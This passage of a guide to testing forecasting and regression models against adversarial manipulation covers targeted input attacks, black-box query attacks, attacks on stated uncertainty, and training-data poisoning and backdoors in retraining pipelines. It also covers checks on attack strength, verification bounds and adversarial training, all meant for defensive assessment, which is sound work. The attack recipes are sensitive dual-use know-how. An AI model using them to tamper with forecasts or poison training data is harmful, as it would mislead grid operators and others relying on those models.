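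| Falling | 0 | 100 − 20τ | 80, 60, 40, 20 | Other plants start up for no reason |
| Constant | 0 | 40 | 40, 40, 40, 40 | Nobody prepares for the peak |
| Drifting | 1 | 5τ | 35, 50, 65, 60 | The early hours look right and the later ones do not |
| Scaled down | 0.5 | 0 | 15, 20, 25, 20 | The operator buys power it does not need |
| Flipped | −1 | 80 | 50, 40, 30, 40 | Other plants ramp the wrong way |
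| One hour offset | 1 | −20 in hour 3 | 30, 40, 30, 40 | The forecast misses the busiest hour |

Zhang and colleagues flip a series by changing its sign, which would turn a power forecast negative. Here, adding 80 after the sign change reflects the forecast around its average of 40 instead. Testers can use the column of attackers' aims in the input inventory to help choose which targets to run. For example, a trader might want a rising forecast, while someone hiding a storm would want a constant one. The assessment should report results for each target separately, since an attack can fail to move a model's forecast towards one target but bring it close to another.

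An attacker can also target particular moments. Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues attacked household electricity forecasts only when the model's prediction interval (the range it expects the true value to fall in) was wider than usual. They treat a wide interval as a sign of confidence, but it normally indicates uncertainty, so their attack may have picked moments when the forecast was already poor. A tester who uses this rule should compare the errors with and without the attack at the same moments. Otherwise, error that was already present will look like damage from the attack.

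### Quick attacks from the Jacobian

PGD with 100 steps needs 100 gradient calculations per input. Gupta and colleagues use a shortcut based on the Jacobian, the table of how fast each output changes with each input. For small changes e, the output is approximately

f(x + e) ≈ f(x) + J · e

and the worst e then follows directly from J. In the two-mast example, J is (16, −3). If each input may change by 0.5 m/s, the worst upward perturbation is +0.5 and −0.5, and the formula predicts a rise of 0.5 × (16 + 3) = 9.5 points. The actual rise is 9.75. The opposite perturbation is equally strong according to the approximation, so the tester tries both and keeps the one with the larger error.

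An eight-hour forecast has a Jacobian with eight rows, one for each hour. The tester adds up the absolute values in each row and attacks the most exposed hour, the one whose row has the largest total. This suits an acceptance limit that applies to every hour. Other budgets lead to different attacks; for example, if the budget limits the total size of the changes, the attack changes only the most sensitive input.

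Gupta and colleagues found that following the shortcut with a step-by-step search made the attack only marginally stronger on the small networks they studied. The approximation gets worse as the perturbation budget grows or the model curves more sharply, so testing a large network still requires PGD.

The shortcut can also attack only chosen inputs, which helps show which sensors need protection. On the flight data, leaving the categories, such as airline and aircraft type, out of the attack did not change the damage. On data from a power plant, attacking three of the four inputs caused 85% of the output shift caused by attacking all four. On wine data, attacking eight of the eleven inputs did slightly more damage than attacking all eleven. The true worst case for all eleven must be at least as damaging as for the eight, because an attacker with access to every input could change only those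 eight. The shortcut therefore finds approximate answers, and the same comparison is an easy check on any attack.

### Black-box attacks

Some models do not provide usable gradients, for instance because a supplier offers only an online service. The tester can estimate each gradient by nudging one input at a time and watching the output:

gradient for input i ≈ [ L(x + h in input i) − L(x − h in input i) ] / 2h

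In the two-mast example with h = 0.1 m/s, the squared error is 21.25 at v₁ = 8.1 and 1.99 at v₁ = 7.9. The estimated derivative is (21.25 − 1.99) / 0.2 = 96.3, close to the true value of 96. The tester can use these estimates in the PGD formula. Researchers call this zeroth-order optimisation (ZOO).

Estimating one full gradient from queries takes two queries per input, or 256 for a history of 128 readings and 17,000 for a map with 8,500 cells. Attacks that use these estimates can still do damage. In a ten-week simulation in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks* (2019), one such attack led to load shedding (deliberate power cuts) on 31% of days.

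The Simple Black-box Attack (SimBA) does not estimate gradients at all:

1. Pick a direction at random from a fixed list, such as "raise reading 40".
2. Take a small step that way and keep it if the attack improves.
3. If it does not, try the opposite step and keep that if it helps.
4. Otherwise undo the change and pick another direction.

Each direction can change a single reading, add a smooth wave across the whole history, or add a wavelet, which changes a short or long block of readings together. Wavelets worked best for Zhang and colleagues, followed by single readings.

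An attacker can also train a substitute model, compute the attack on it and send the result to the real model. Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, tested this with a hypothetical winery that misreports its laboratory measurements to raise a rating agency's valuation. An attacker who had the training data but used a different network did almost as well as one with full knowledge of the model. When the attacker had only a third of the data, the valuation typically missed the attacker's target of 3 by 0.73. When the attacker had only seven of the eleven measurements, it missed by 0.43 if those were the most informative and by 1.36 if they were the least informative. Keeping the network's design secret therefore gave almost no protection in this case, but restricting the data helped somewhat.

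An attack built without knowledge of the model can cause more error than a badly tuned gradient attack. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting* (2026) compares the two on daily births in the United States. PGD, the gradient attack, barely changed the forecaster's average error, from 379.1 to 379.5, while the black-box attack raised it to 922.4. A tester who had run only PGD would have called this model robust. A black-box attack is therefore worth running even when a model's gradients are available.

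The assessment should include the number of queries the attack used. A tester can send as many as the computer allows, while a real attacker may be able to send only a few before someone notices. A test with a realistic query limit measures that attacker's chances of success rather than the worst case.

### Attacks on the stated uncertainty

Many regression models output an uncertainty estimate with each prediction, and operators may use it to set their reserves. If an attack makes a wrong forecast look certain, nobody prepares for the error. If it makes a good forecast look uncertain, the operator may pay for unneeded reserves or switch to a worse backup.

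Arce and colleagues attacked Bayesian regression models, which output a probability distribution over the possible values. They used two kinds of attack. One moves an average of the distribution, such as the expected value, towards a chosen number. The other reshapes the whole distribution by solving

minimise KL( target distribution ‖ model's distribution for the altered input )

over all altered inputs in the budget. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two distributions are and is zero when they match. The attacker needs only random samples from the model's distribution to estimate the gradients.

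The attack budget was a limit on the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. On Californian house prices, the attacks aimed to move the expected value to twice the average price. The typical distance from that target fell from 2.27 without an attack to 0.36 at a budget of 0.2. Predictions of buildings' energy use were harder to manipulate, and the distance fell only from 5.96 to 4.94. In the wine example, a budget of 0.7 raised the predicted probability of a quality score above 7.5 from almost zero to more than 0.9.

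Uncertainty has two parts, and an attacker can mainly change one. In the study's simple linear models, altering the inputs does not affect the part that comes from randomness in the process itself, such as gusts too short to forecast. The other part comes from a lack of training data and grows when an input moves away from the training examples. With only ten training examples, the attack could increase the uncertainty this way, although a moderate budget was not enough to double the spread at a point in the middle of the data. In tests on image classifiers, raising uncertainty was easier than lowering it. It is unclear whether this holds for regression, so a tester should try both.

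Some developers use conformal prediction instead. This method measures the model's errors on held-out data, then adds a margin on either side of each prediction so that the range contains the true value a chosen share of the time, such as 90%. The guarantee depends on new inputs resembling the held-out ones, and an attacker can break that condition. As *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) explains, the ranges may then miss the true value or become too wide to be useful. With a margin of 10 points, the two-mast model's clean range of 33 to 53 would contain the true value of 40, but its range after the untargeted attack, 42.75 to 62.75, would not.

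*Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (2025) found that calibrating the margin on attacked inputs makes the predictions more robust. The tester should report how often the range contains the true value and how wide the range is, both with and without the attack. The width matters because a range of 0 to 100% would always contain the true value.

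### Six time-series foundation models

An operator who downloads a pretrained forecasting model has not chosen its training data and may know little about its weaknesses. Zhang and colleagues attacked six such models on eight data sets, including road traffic, electricity, weather, solar power and births. They ran the PGD attack for 300 steps and limited the ZOO attack to 500 queries. The attack budgets combined four sizes of change with four settings for the share of readings altered, which ranged from a quarter to all of them.

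The table shows how much the average error rose as a multiple of the clean error, averaged over the budgets and data sets. A value of 1 means the error doubled.

| Model | Rise under PGD | Rise under SimBA |
|---|---|---|
| TimesFM | 33.1 | 2.24 |
| Moirai | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| UniTS | 0.47 | 0.07 |
| TimeMoE | 0.31 | 0.77 |
| TabPFN-TS | not possible | 1.35 |
| Chronos | not possible | 0.43 |

TimesFM was among the most accurate models on clean data and by far the most vulnerable. TimeMoE appeared the most robust under PGD, but SimBA did more than twice as much damage to it while using far less information about the model. A white-box attacker could also run SimBA, so the PGD figure understates the danger. Zhang and colleagues suspect that TimeMoE's gating, which sends each input to different parts of the network, disrupts the gradients. Chronos and TabPFN-TS sort their inputs into bins, so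 ordinary gradients are unavailable and only black-box attacks worked.

UniTS was the most robust model overall. The researchers attribute this to its training on several tasks at once, but they did not test this by training it another way. ZOO was the weakest attack, probably in part because of the query limit. Estimating one full gradient takes two queries for each of the 128 readings, or 256 in total, so 500 queries are too few for even two full gradients.

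Untargeted attacks did more damage as the budget grew. Targeted attacks improved only up to a point. Beyond that, a larger budget brought the forecast no closer to the attacker's target and sometimes made it overshoot, which suggests that the attack needs smaller steps. The most recent readings were usually the most sensitive, so an operator who can check only part of the history before each forecast should start with those.

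Larger versions of a model were generally more vulnerable to PGD. The exception was TimesFM, whose version with 200 million parameters was more vulnerable than the one with 500 million. The researchers attributed this to the larger version's poor clean accuracy, which makes any relative increase in error look smaller. Under SimBA, size had no consistent effect. An operator therefore cannot assume that test results for the small version apply to the large one.

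In the targeted attacks on TimesFM, PGD closed between 58% and 80% of the distance to targets that scaled, flipped or tilted the whole forecast, but only 27% to 47% when the target changed just part of it. With UniTS, some of the attacks on part of the forecast left it about seven times as far from the target as before. The attacker could have done better by changing nothing, so these scores show a failed attack rather than strong resistance, and a better attack might succeed.

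### Poisoning models that retrain on their feeds

All the attacks so far are evasion attacks, which alter the inputs of a finished model. A poisoning attack alters the data that the model learns from. A model that never changes after deployment needs protection against poisoning only during development, but one that retrains every week on its own feeds gives an attacker a new chance each time. *Manipulating Machine Learning* (2018), the first systematic study of poisoning in linear regression, argued that regular updates make such attacks easier.

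Unlike evasion, tampering with the training data causes errors even when the live inputs are correct. Suppose an intruder raises the recorded power by 20 points in 10% of the training examples, spread evenly over all conditions. An ordinary linear model fitted to these data will forecast about 2 points too high in every hour. If the intruder instead raises the power only in the windiest 10% of hours, a flexible model can learn to forecast 20 points too high in those hours and accurately in the rest. The average error rises by only about 2 points, although the forecast is badly wrong in the weather that matters most. The errors continue after the tampering stops, until someone retrains the model on clean data.

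*Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* (2020) studied data poisoning in models that recommend doses of warfarin, a blood thinner, and concluded that even an individual could carry out such an attack. In *BadTime* (2025), poisoned data plant a backdoor in a forecasting model, and a particular pattern in the inputs later triggers it. Ordinary error figures would miss this kind of attack.

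A poisoning test repeats the retraining with altered data:

1. Set aside trusted data that no outside supplier can change, and use them only for measuring errors. If the test data come from the same feed as the training data, the attacker may have altered both, and the model will look accurate.
2. Use the input inventory to estimate what share of the training data one supplier or one group of sensors controls.
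3. Alter that share in simple ways that pass the input checks, such as an offset, a slow drift or a change that affects only certain weather.
4. Retrain with the real pipeline, including any software that filters the data.
5. Compare the error with that of a model retrained on unaltered data, both overall and for each important operating condition. Repeat both runs several times, because training results vary by chance.

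Models that update continuously need a longer test that adds a little altered data to each of many updates. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) points out that studies of such models do not fully cover contamination of a fixed training archive, so an operator who uses both continuous updates and a fixed archive should test both. There is little published guidance, and *Online AutoML* (2026) describes the security of automated pipelines that learn continuously as sparsely studied.

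The simple alterations in the third step do not show what a careful attacker could achieve. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, studied attackers who cause less damage in order to be harder to detect. The researchers tested three existing defences on four data sets, with linear models and neural networks. The attacker knew the training data and the model but not which defence was in use.

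The defences protected poorly. They tend to treat training examples that fit the model badly as suspicious, but stealthy examples lie close to the genuine ones. One defence, in a simple demonstration, threw out several genuine examples and none of the poisoned ones. The researchers express the benefit of a defence as

defence gain = (error without the defence − error with it) / error without the defence

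If the error is 10 points without a filter and 12 with it, the gain is −20%. Against the stealthiest attacks, the gain was negative for most defences. Those attacks also did the least damage to unprotected models, so much of the loss may have come from discarding good data. The researchers propose their own filter, which accounts for the model's uncertainty and did better when there were many stealthy examples.

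An operator who already filters training data should therefore run the fourth step with the filter on and off, using both altered and unaltered data. The runs on unaltered data show how much the filter worsens the model's predictions when nobody is attacking, which is probably most of the time.

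## Checking that the attack was strong enough, and proving bounds

If an attack pushes the model's error past the acceptance limit, the model has failed, and anyone can confirm this by replaying the altered input. If the error stays within the limit, the model may be robust, or the search may have missed a perturbation that would push it past. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) calls robustness a negative goal, because establishing it means showing that no attack works.

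The worst error within the budget is at least the error that the strongest attack reaches and at most the proved bound. Suppose the attack reaches an error of 12 points and the bound is 18. The model fails if the acceptance limit is 10 points and passes if it is 20. If the limit is 15, the result is undecided, and the tester has to find a stronger attack or a tighter bound.

### Checks on a failed attack

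Carlini and colleagues wrote their advice because other researchers kept breaking new defences soon after publication. They argue that running existing attacks with default settings is not enough, since those settings were tuned on other models. The table lists checks to run when an attack fails.

| Check | How to run it | What a bad result reveals |
|---|---|---|
| More steps | Double the number of steps until the error stops rising | The search stopped too early |
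| Several starting points | Start from many random points within the budget and keep the worst result | The search got stuck |
| Huge budget | Enlarge the budget until the attack must succeed | The attack software is faulty |
| Random noise | Try several hundred random perturbations of the same size | Noise that does more damage than the attack points to useless gradients |
| Black-box attack | Run an attack that uses only inputs and outputs | The same, in cases that noise is too weak to expose |
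| Gradient comparison | Nudge single inputs and compare the change in output with the gradient | Something between input and output hides or breaks the gradients |

The first check is to double the number of attack steps, which requires only more computing time. If going from 100 steps to 200 raises the worst error found from 20 to 24 points, the 100-step attack stopped too early, and the tester should double the steps again.

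Several starting points help because PGD climbs to a nearby peak in the error, which may not be the highest one. If one random start in 20 leads to the highest peak, 20 starts will find it 64% of the time and 100 starts 99% of the time. For one set of problems in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, the designers ran PGD with 1,000 restarts to remove images that an attack could break.

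Running the attack with the huge budget tests whether the attack is strong enough. If every wind speed may take any value from 0 to 75 m/s, the attacker can supply a calm day or a gale, and the forecast should change accordingly. The tester can also replace the whole input with another day's data, and the attack should do at least as much damage as that replacement.

### Hidden gradients

PGD raised the forecast of the previous section's two-mast model, v₁² − 3v₂, from 43 to 52.75, with readings of 8 and 7 m/s and a budget of 0.5 m/s. Suppose the developer now rounds each wind speed to the nearest 0.5 m/s before it reaches the model. A small change to a reading usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradients are zero, PGD never moves the inputs, and the forecast stays at 43.

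The rounding has made the model easier to attack, although the model now looks perfectly robust. Readings of 8.3 and 6.7 m/s round to 8.5 and 6.5 and give 52.75 again, so the attacker needs changes of only 0.3 m/s. Random noise exposes the problem, because both readings round the harmful way in about one draw in 16. The tester can then repair the attack by calculating the gradients as if there were no rounding and applying the resulting input changes to the real model.

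Gradient masking stops attacks that follow gradients without removing the harmful perturbations. Carlini and colleagues mention that an attack can get around it by recovering the gradients through queries or by targeting a different measure of error. Masking can be accidental, for example when software sorts readings into bins or clips them. If a model adds new random noise to every prediction, its gradients vary from run to run, and the attack should average several of them at each step.

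### Attacks built for the model

The checks in the table catch common errors, but a model can pass all of them and still have a weakness. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend adaptive attacks, in which the tester considers why standard attacks might fail against the model's specific defence and changes them accordingly. For example, if the operator's software rejects readings that differ too much from their neighbours, the tester should look for perturbations that keep neighbouring readings consistent.

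The tester should also assume that the attacker knows how the defence works. Carlini and colleagues let the defender keep a small secret, such as a new random number for each prediction, if it is easy to replace and nobody can work it out by querying the system. A fixed secret number added to every output would not qualify, because an attacker could find it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

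*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) applied this approach to thirteen defences. The researchers read each defence's paper for reasons it might still be vulnerable, studied its source code and then developed attacks on it. They describe their steps in the order they took them, including failed attempts. A robustness assessment should do the same so that readers can judge how hard the tester tried.

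More recently, researchers have built test problems with known answers, which show what an attack misses. One set of 60 problems in the 2026 verification contest includes harmful inputs that the designers made hard for PGD to find. A simple program that searched with PGD found none of them, while the most successful program found 45. These problems are artificial, so PGD will usually miss less than this, but they show that a model can have many real failures even when PGD finds none.

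### Computing a bound

To see how a program computes a bound, take an invented network that reads one wind speed v, in m/s, and forecasts power in megawatts:

power = max(0, v − 7) − max(0, v − 9)

The two "max" terms are its neurons. Each one applies ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. The forecast is zero up to 7 m/s, rises to 2 MW at 9 m/s and then stays flat, like a simple power curve. The reading is 8 m/s, so the clean forecast is 1 MW. The budget is 2 m/s, so v can be anything from 6 to 10 m/s.

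The simplest method passes intervals through the network:

1. v − 7 lies between −1 and 3, so the first neuron's output lies between 0 and 3.
2. v − 9 lies between −3 and 1, so the second neuron's output lies between 0 and 1.
3. The forecast is therefore at least 0 − 1 = −1 and at most 3 − 0 = 3.

The true range is 0 to 2 MW. The interval result is valid but loose because its upper limit of 3 combines the first neuron's output at 10 m/s with an output of the second neuron that occurs only at 9 m/s or below. This looseness tends to grow from layer to layer in deeper networks.

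A tighter method, linear relaxation, keeps track of how each neuron depends on v. It replaces each bent ReLU curve with a straight line above it and another below it. Between 6 and 10 m/s, the first neuron's output is never above 0.75(v − 6), and the second's is never below 0.75(v − 9). This gives

power ≤ 0.75(v − 6) − 0.75(v − 9) = 2.25

The wind speed cancels out, so the limit holds over the whole range. The same approach gives a lower limit of 0.25(v − 7) − 0.25(v − 6) = −0.25. With a slope of 0 or 1 for the line below the second neuron, the upper limit would have been 3 again. α,β-CROWN, the winner of the 2026 contest, therefore uses gradients to search for good slopes.

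An exact method considers each combination of neurons being on (above zero) or off. Below 7 m/s both neurons are off and the power is 0. Between 7 and 9 m/s only the first is on and the power rises from 0 to 2. Above 9 m/s both are on and the power stays at 2. Mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) automates this by giving each neuron a variable that is either 0 or 1. Each neuron that might switch can double the number of combinations, so 32 neurons have up to 4.3 billion, although a good solver rules out most of them in groups.

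Branch and bound splits the problem into parts and calculates a relaxed bound for each. In the example, splitting the wind speeds at 8 m/s gives bounds of 0 to 1 MW for the lower half and 1 to 2 MW for the upper half, which together give the exact range of 0 to 2 MW.

| Method | Range of the forecast (MW) | Largest change from the clean forecast (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | −1 to 3 | 2 |
| Linear relaxation | −0.25 to 2.25 | 1.25 |
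| Exact, or relaxation with one split | 0 to 2 | 1 |

If the system can tolerate a change of 1.5 MW, the intervals leave the question open and the relaxation settles it.

If the acceptance limit is measured from the true value, the tester has to convert the output range into an error. For a lower limit ℓ, an upper limit u and a true value y:

worst error ≤ max( |ℓ − y|, |u − y| )

If the true power is 1.5 MW, the relaxed limits of −0.25 and 2.25 guarantee an error of at most 1.75 MW.

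### The fuel injection sensor

Wong and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon University and Bosch, applied these methods to their virtual fuel sensor in 2020. The network had to be small enough for an engine controller, so it had one hidden layer of 32 neurons. They trained it on 20,000 examples and tested it on 1,000. They limited the size of the perturbations based on observed sensor noise.

The next table shows the mean relative error, in percent, of four versions. The random-noise error is an average over 1,000 draws from the budget. PGD took ten steps. An MILP solver calculated the exact worst case, and the last column shows a relaxed bound.

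| Training | Clean | Random noise | PGD | Exact worst case | Relaxed bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 6.61 | 8.76 | 43.88 | 45.63 | 50.09 |
| On randomly altered inputs | 6.79 | 7.86 | 33.38 | 35.07 | 40.29 |
| Provably robust | 10.78 | 10.89 | 16.40 | 16.51 | 16.84 |
| Robust for large fuel quantities | 6.53 | 8.21 | 34.26 | 35.55 | 38.78 |

Random noise raised the standard model's error by about 2 percentage points, while the worst perturbations within the same budget raised it by 39. PGD reached 96% of the exact worst case, so even a ten-step attack can be strong on a small network. Without the solver, the tester would have known only that the worst case lay between 43.88% and 50.09%. The solver took 15 to 20 minutes for all 1,000 test examples, or about a second each.

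For each of the 1,000 test examples, the solver found the largest error that any allowed noise could cause, and Wong and colleagues averaged these errors to get the worst-case figures. The error on a single prediction can be much larger than the average, so checking an acceptance limit that applies to every prediction requires the largest of the 1,000 values.

The provably robust version was trained to minimise the largest squared error allowed by the relaxed bounds, which were calculated during training. This cut the exact worst case from 45.63% to 16.51% but raised clean error from 6.61% to 10.78%. The relaxed bound was also within 0.33 points of the exact value, compared with 4.46 points for the standard model, so a network trained this way is easier to verify.

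Accuracy matters more at large fuel quantities, so they also trained a version that is robust mainly there. It minimises

0.8 × ordinary loss on all data + 0.2 × robust loss on large quantities

where "large" means at least 60% of the maximum. The table shows the clean error followed by the exact worst case for three parts of the output range, in percent.

| Fuel quantity (share of maximum) | Standard | Provably robust | Robust for large quantities |
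|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 15.96 / 125.43 | 19.79 / 34.52 | 14.33 / 107.48 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 2.87 / 19.82 | 7.32 / 10.41 | 3.24 / 11.97 |
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 2.53 / 15.14 | 6.76 / 9.05 | 2.78 / 9.03 |

In the top fifth of the range, the last version has almost the same worst case as the fully robust one, with less than half its clean error. Over all large quantities, its proved bound is 10.69%, compared with 17.78% for the standard model, and its clean error is 3% instead of 2.7%. At the bottom of the range, however, its worst case is still above 100%. This would not be visible in an overall average, so the assessment should report bounds separately for each part of the output range that has its own limit.

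The bounds also apply only around the 1,000 tested inputs. A new reading in a running engine has no guarantee of its own unless the controller calculates one. Some tests avoid this gap by covering a whole region of inputs. For example, the contest's models of aircraft component life must keep their output within an expected range whenever the inputs stay within given ranges.

### Network sizes in 2025 and 2026

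Verification programs can now handle networks far larger than the fuel-sensor network. In the yearly contest, each program receives a network, a property and a time limit, and must prove the property or produce a counterexample. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report that the best programs were converging on relaxation with branch and bound, run on graphics processors. The same approach won in 2026, when α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track.

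Splitting makes a large difference. In 2026, a deliberately simple program that used relaxation without splitting proved 544 properties, while α,β-CROWN proved 1,982. An early version of a program that used intervals with splitting proved 254. These figures compare the methods only roughly because the programs also differ in other ways.

The table shows the best result on some of the 2026 problem sets.

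| Model | Parameters | Inputs | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft component life (regression) | 60,000 to 262,000 | 400 to 800 | 62 of 62 |
| Power grid operation (regression) | 4,000 to 680,000 | 22 to 402 | 68 of 69 |
| Image classifier, ResNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 178 of 200 |
| Image classifier, VGG-16 | 138 million | 150,000 | 18 of 18 |
| Image classifiers, vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 200 of 200 (second best: 123) |

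Seven programs solved all the aircraft problems, so exact answers are a realistic goal for a sensor model of that size. The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. VGG-16 is about 2,000 times as large as the transformers, but some of its problems change only a single pixel, and its layers are simpler. Difficulty also depends on how the problems were selected. For the transformers, the designers removed every image that a basic method could easily verify or that PGD could break.

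That selection also makes the transformer results hard to check. A program called ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems, but without the known counterexamples, a false proof was unlikely to be caught. Elsewhere in the contest, ten of ACT's answers were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. NeuralSAT, which came fourth overall, had 94 such answers. The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 3,108 problems with no such answers, although its developers built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

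A tester should therefore check the verification program as well as the model:

- Find out what "verified" means. SobolBox, another entrant, searches for extreme outputs by sampling, and its developer describes its positive answers as high-confidence but unsound, so they are not proofs.
- Run a second program from a different team and investigate any disagreement.
- Compare the bound with the attacks. If an attack within the budget causes a larger error than the "proved" bound allows, one of the two programs is faulty, or they are testing different models or budgets.
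- Leave a margin for rounding. Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that broke a property on one computer but not on another, because the hardware rounded differently. A bound just under the acceptance limit is too close.

The largest inputs in the 2026 contest had 1.2 million values, and on those inputs the programs produced only counterexamples. GenCast, the weather model from the planning section, reads more than 10 million values, so a useful proof for a model like that is probably not yet possible.

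### Guarantees from random draws

For a model of any size, the repeated noise test can provide a statistical guarantee. The tester counts as a failure any prediction whose error exceeds the acceptance limit. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent draws is

(1 − p)ⁿ

With a failure rate of 0.1%, 3,000 draws would all pass only 5% of the time. So if a tester makes 3,000 draws and sees no failure, the rate is below about 0.1% with 95% confidence. As a rule of thumb, the limit after n draws without a failure is 3/n, so showing that failures are rarer than one in a million takes about 3 million draws. The test is still valid if a few draws fail, but the limit rises to 0.16% with one failure in 3,000 draws and 0.21% with two.

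Random testing is unlikely to find very rare failures. In an example from Carlini and colleagues, a system fails once in a billion times, and a million random tests would have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the problem.

A guarantee based on random perturbations does not extend to attacks. In *Towards Precise Observations of Neural Model Robustness in Classification*, Mu and Lim (2024) measured the robustness of the same image classifiers to random perturbations and to PGD attacks. For each image, they drew random perturbations until an exact binomial test showed whether the failure rate was above or below a threshold of one in 10,000. With ordinary training, at least 84% of images had a failure rate below the threshold, yet the model withstood PGD on only 1.25% of images. The model with the best sampling result, at least 91% of images below the threshold, was the easiest to attack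 and withstood PGD on 0.71%. These models are classifiers, but the fuel sensor showed a similar gap.

The draws also have to be independent, which is easy to get wrong with time series. A tester who makes 1,000 noisy copies of each of 300 recorded inputs has 300,000 predictions but only 300 different situations. If none of the predictions fails, the result supports a very low failure rate for those 300 inputs. For new inputs, it shows only that this kind of noise would readily cause a failure in probably fewer than about 1% of them. The claim about new inputs also assumes that the 300 are a random sample of operating conditions. If they are consecutive hours, they cover less than two weeks of weather, so the tester should draw them from the whole year instead.

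## Scoring the results: two wind power forecasting models

By this stage the tester has thousands of altered forecasts and must summarize their errors in a few numbers. Heinrich and colleagues provide a good worked example because they ran the same attacks on two very different wind power models and reported both plain errors and scores they designed themselves.

### The two models and the attacks

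The farm model forecasts the power output of a single wind farm for each of the next eight hours. It is an LSTM (long short-term memory network), which processes a series one step at a time. One part of the network processes the farm's measured power over the past 12 hours. A second part forecasts each hour's power in turn, using that hour's predicted wind speed and the power forecast for the previous hour. The researchers trained a separate network for each of ten Australian farms on data from January 2012 to June 2013 and tested it on the following six months.

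The map model forecasts onshore wind power for the whole of Germany. It is a convolutional neural network (CNN), a type of model used mostly for images. To forecast one hour, it uses five maps of predicted wind speed, covering that hour and the four before it. Each map has 100 by 85 cells, so one hourly forecast depends on 42,500 values. The researchers divided the data, which ran from January 2019 to June 2021, into eight subsets, each with its own network and a three-month test period.

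The attacks changed only the wind speeds, within the budget of about 0.5 m/s. The researchers used 100 PGD steps because doubling the number did not make the attack more successful. They ran the untargeted attack and targeted attacks for the four patterns and four ranges described in the section on computed attacks.

### Errors with and without an attack

The table shows the RMSE as a percentage of installed capacity, averaged over the ten farms or the eight German test periods. The PGD attack here is untargeted.

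| Model | Training | Clean | Noise | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farm (LSTM) | Ordinary | 12.90 | 13.01 | 15.30 |
| Farm (LSTM) | Adversarial | 13.24 | 13.29 | 14.99 |
| Map (CNN) | Ordinary | 5.24 | 5.22 | 46.18 |
| Map (CNN) | Adversarial | 6.22 | 6.21 | 7.77 |

With ordinary training, PGD raised the farm model's error by 2.4 points and made the map model's error almost nine times as high, at 46%. That is extremely bad, because a constant forecast of 50% of capacity could never be more than 50 points off.

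According to the turbine curve that the researchers used to set the budget, a real 0.5 m/s difference in wind speed would justify changing the forecast by at most 10% of rated power. An attacked forecast's error is at most the clean error plus the distance the attack moved the forecast. The attack raised the map model's RMSE from 5.24 to 46.18, so it must have moved that model's forecasts by at least about 41 points (as a root mean square), more than four times the 10-point limit. The farm model's forecasts probably moved by not much more than the 2.4-point rise in their error, well within that limit.

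Testing with random noise alone would have made the map model look more robust, because noise raised only the farm model's error.

### Adversarial training

Heinrich and colleagues then retrained both models on attacked inputs. Ordinary training looks for the network parameters θ that minimise the average error on the training data. Adversarial training minimises the average of the worst errors within the budget S:

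minimise over θ: average of [ max over δ in S of L(f(x + δ), y) ]

Nobody can calculate the inner maximum exactly for networks like these, so the researchers approximated it. In every training iteration they ran the untargeted PGD attack on each example, with the same budget and number of steps as in the test, and trained the network only on the altered inputs. They had to recompute the attacks each time because the most harmful perturbation changes as the network changes.

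The map model's attacked error fell from 46.18% to 7.77%, while its clean error rose by about a fifth. Whether that trade-off is acceptable depends partly on how likely an attack is. The farm model's attacked error fell by only 0.31 points, and its clean error rose by 0.34. Its attacked error varied between farms with a standard deviation of about 1.3 points, so a farm-by-farm comparison would be needed to establish that the gain is real.

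The 7.77% figure needs some caution because the researchers measured it with the same attack they used in training. Training against PGD can produce a network on which PGD works badly but other attacks still succeed. Before relying on the figure, a tester should run a black-box attack and the other checks for failed attacks on the retrained model.

### Does the size of the input explain the difference?

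Heinrich and colleagues suspect that the map model was so vulnerable because its input is so large. An attacker can change eight wind speeds in a farm forecast but 42,500 in an hourly map forecast. They add that models used in practice may also take maps of air pressure, temperature and humidity as input, which would give an attacker even more values to change.

A larger input does not necessarily make a model more vulnerable. If national wind power were an average over n map cells, each cell would have a weight of about 1/n. A shift of 0.5 m/s in every cell would then move the forecast by the same amount whether the map had 100 cells or 10,000.

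Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues explain in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) why networks tend to be more sensitive than this. Developers normally start training from random weights of about 1/√n in size, because much smaller weights would make the signal fade from layer to layer. As in Ribeiro and Schön's example, the worst perturbation makes the effects of all n inputs add up, so the damage grows with √n. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved this for many common networks before training. To test whether it also holds after training, they enlarged small photographs from 32 to as many as 256 pixels a side by copying pixels. The larger versions contained no new information and the networks classified them equally well, but vulnerability grew roughly in proportion to √n. Adversarial training with PGD weakened the effect, and the strongest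 training removed it but reduced accuracy.

Copied pixels are artificial, however. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, started from detailed images and shrank them to between 64 and 400 pixels a side. They trained 192 networks on three sets of images and took the most robust one at each size. The mean squared change needed to fool that network on 90% of images fell from the smallest size to the largest, by a factor of about 6 on one set and more than 20 on another. The typical change per pixel, which is the square root of that figure, fell by a factor of about 2.4 to more than 4.5. The √n rule predicts a factor of 400/64, or about 6, so the effect was weaker than the rule suggests. The researchers leave open whether it comes from the geometry of large inputs, the data or the design of the networks.

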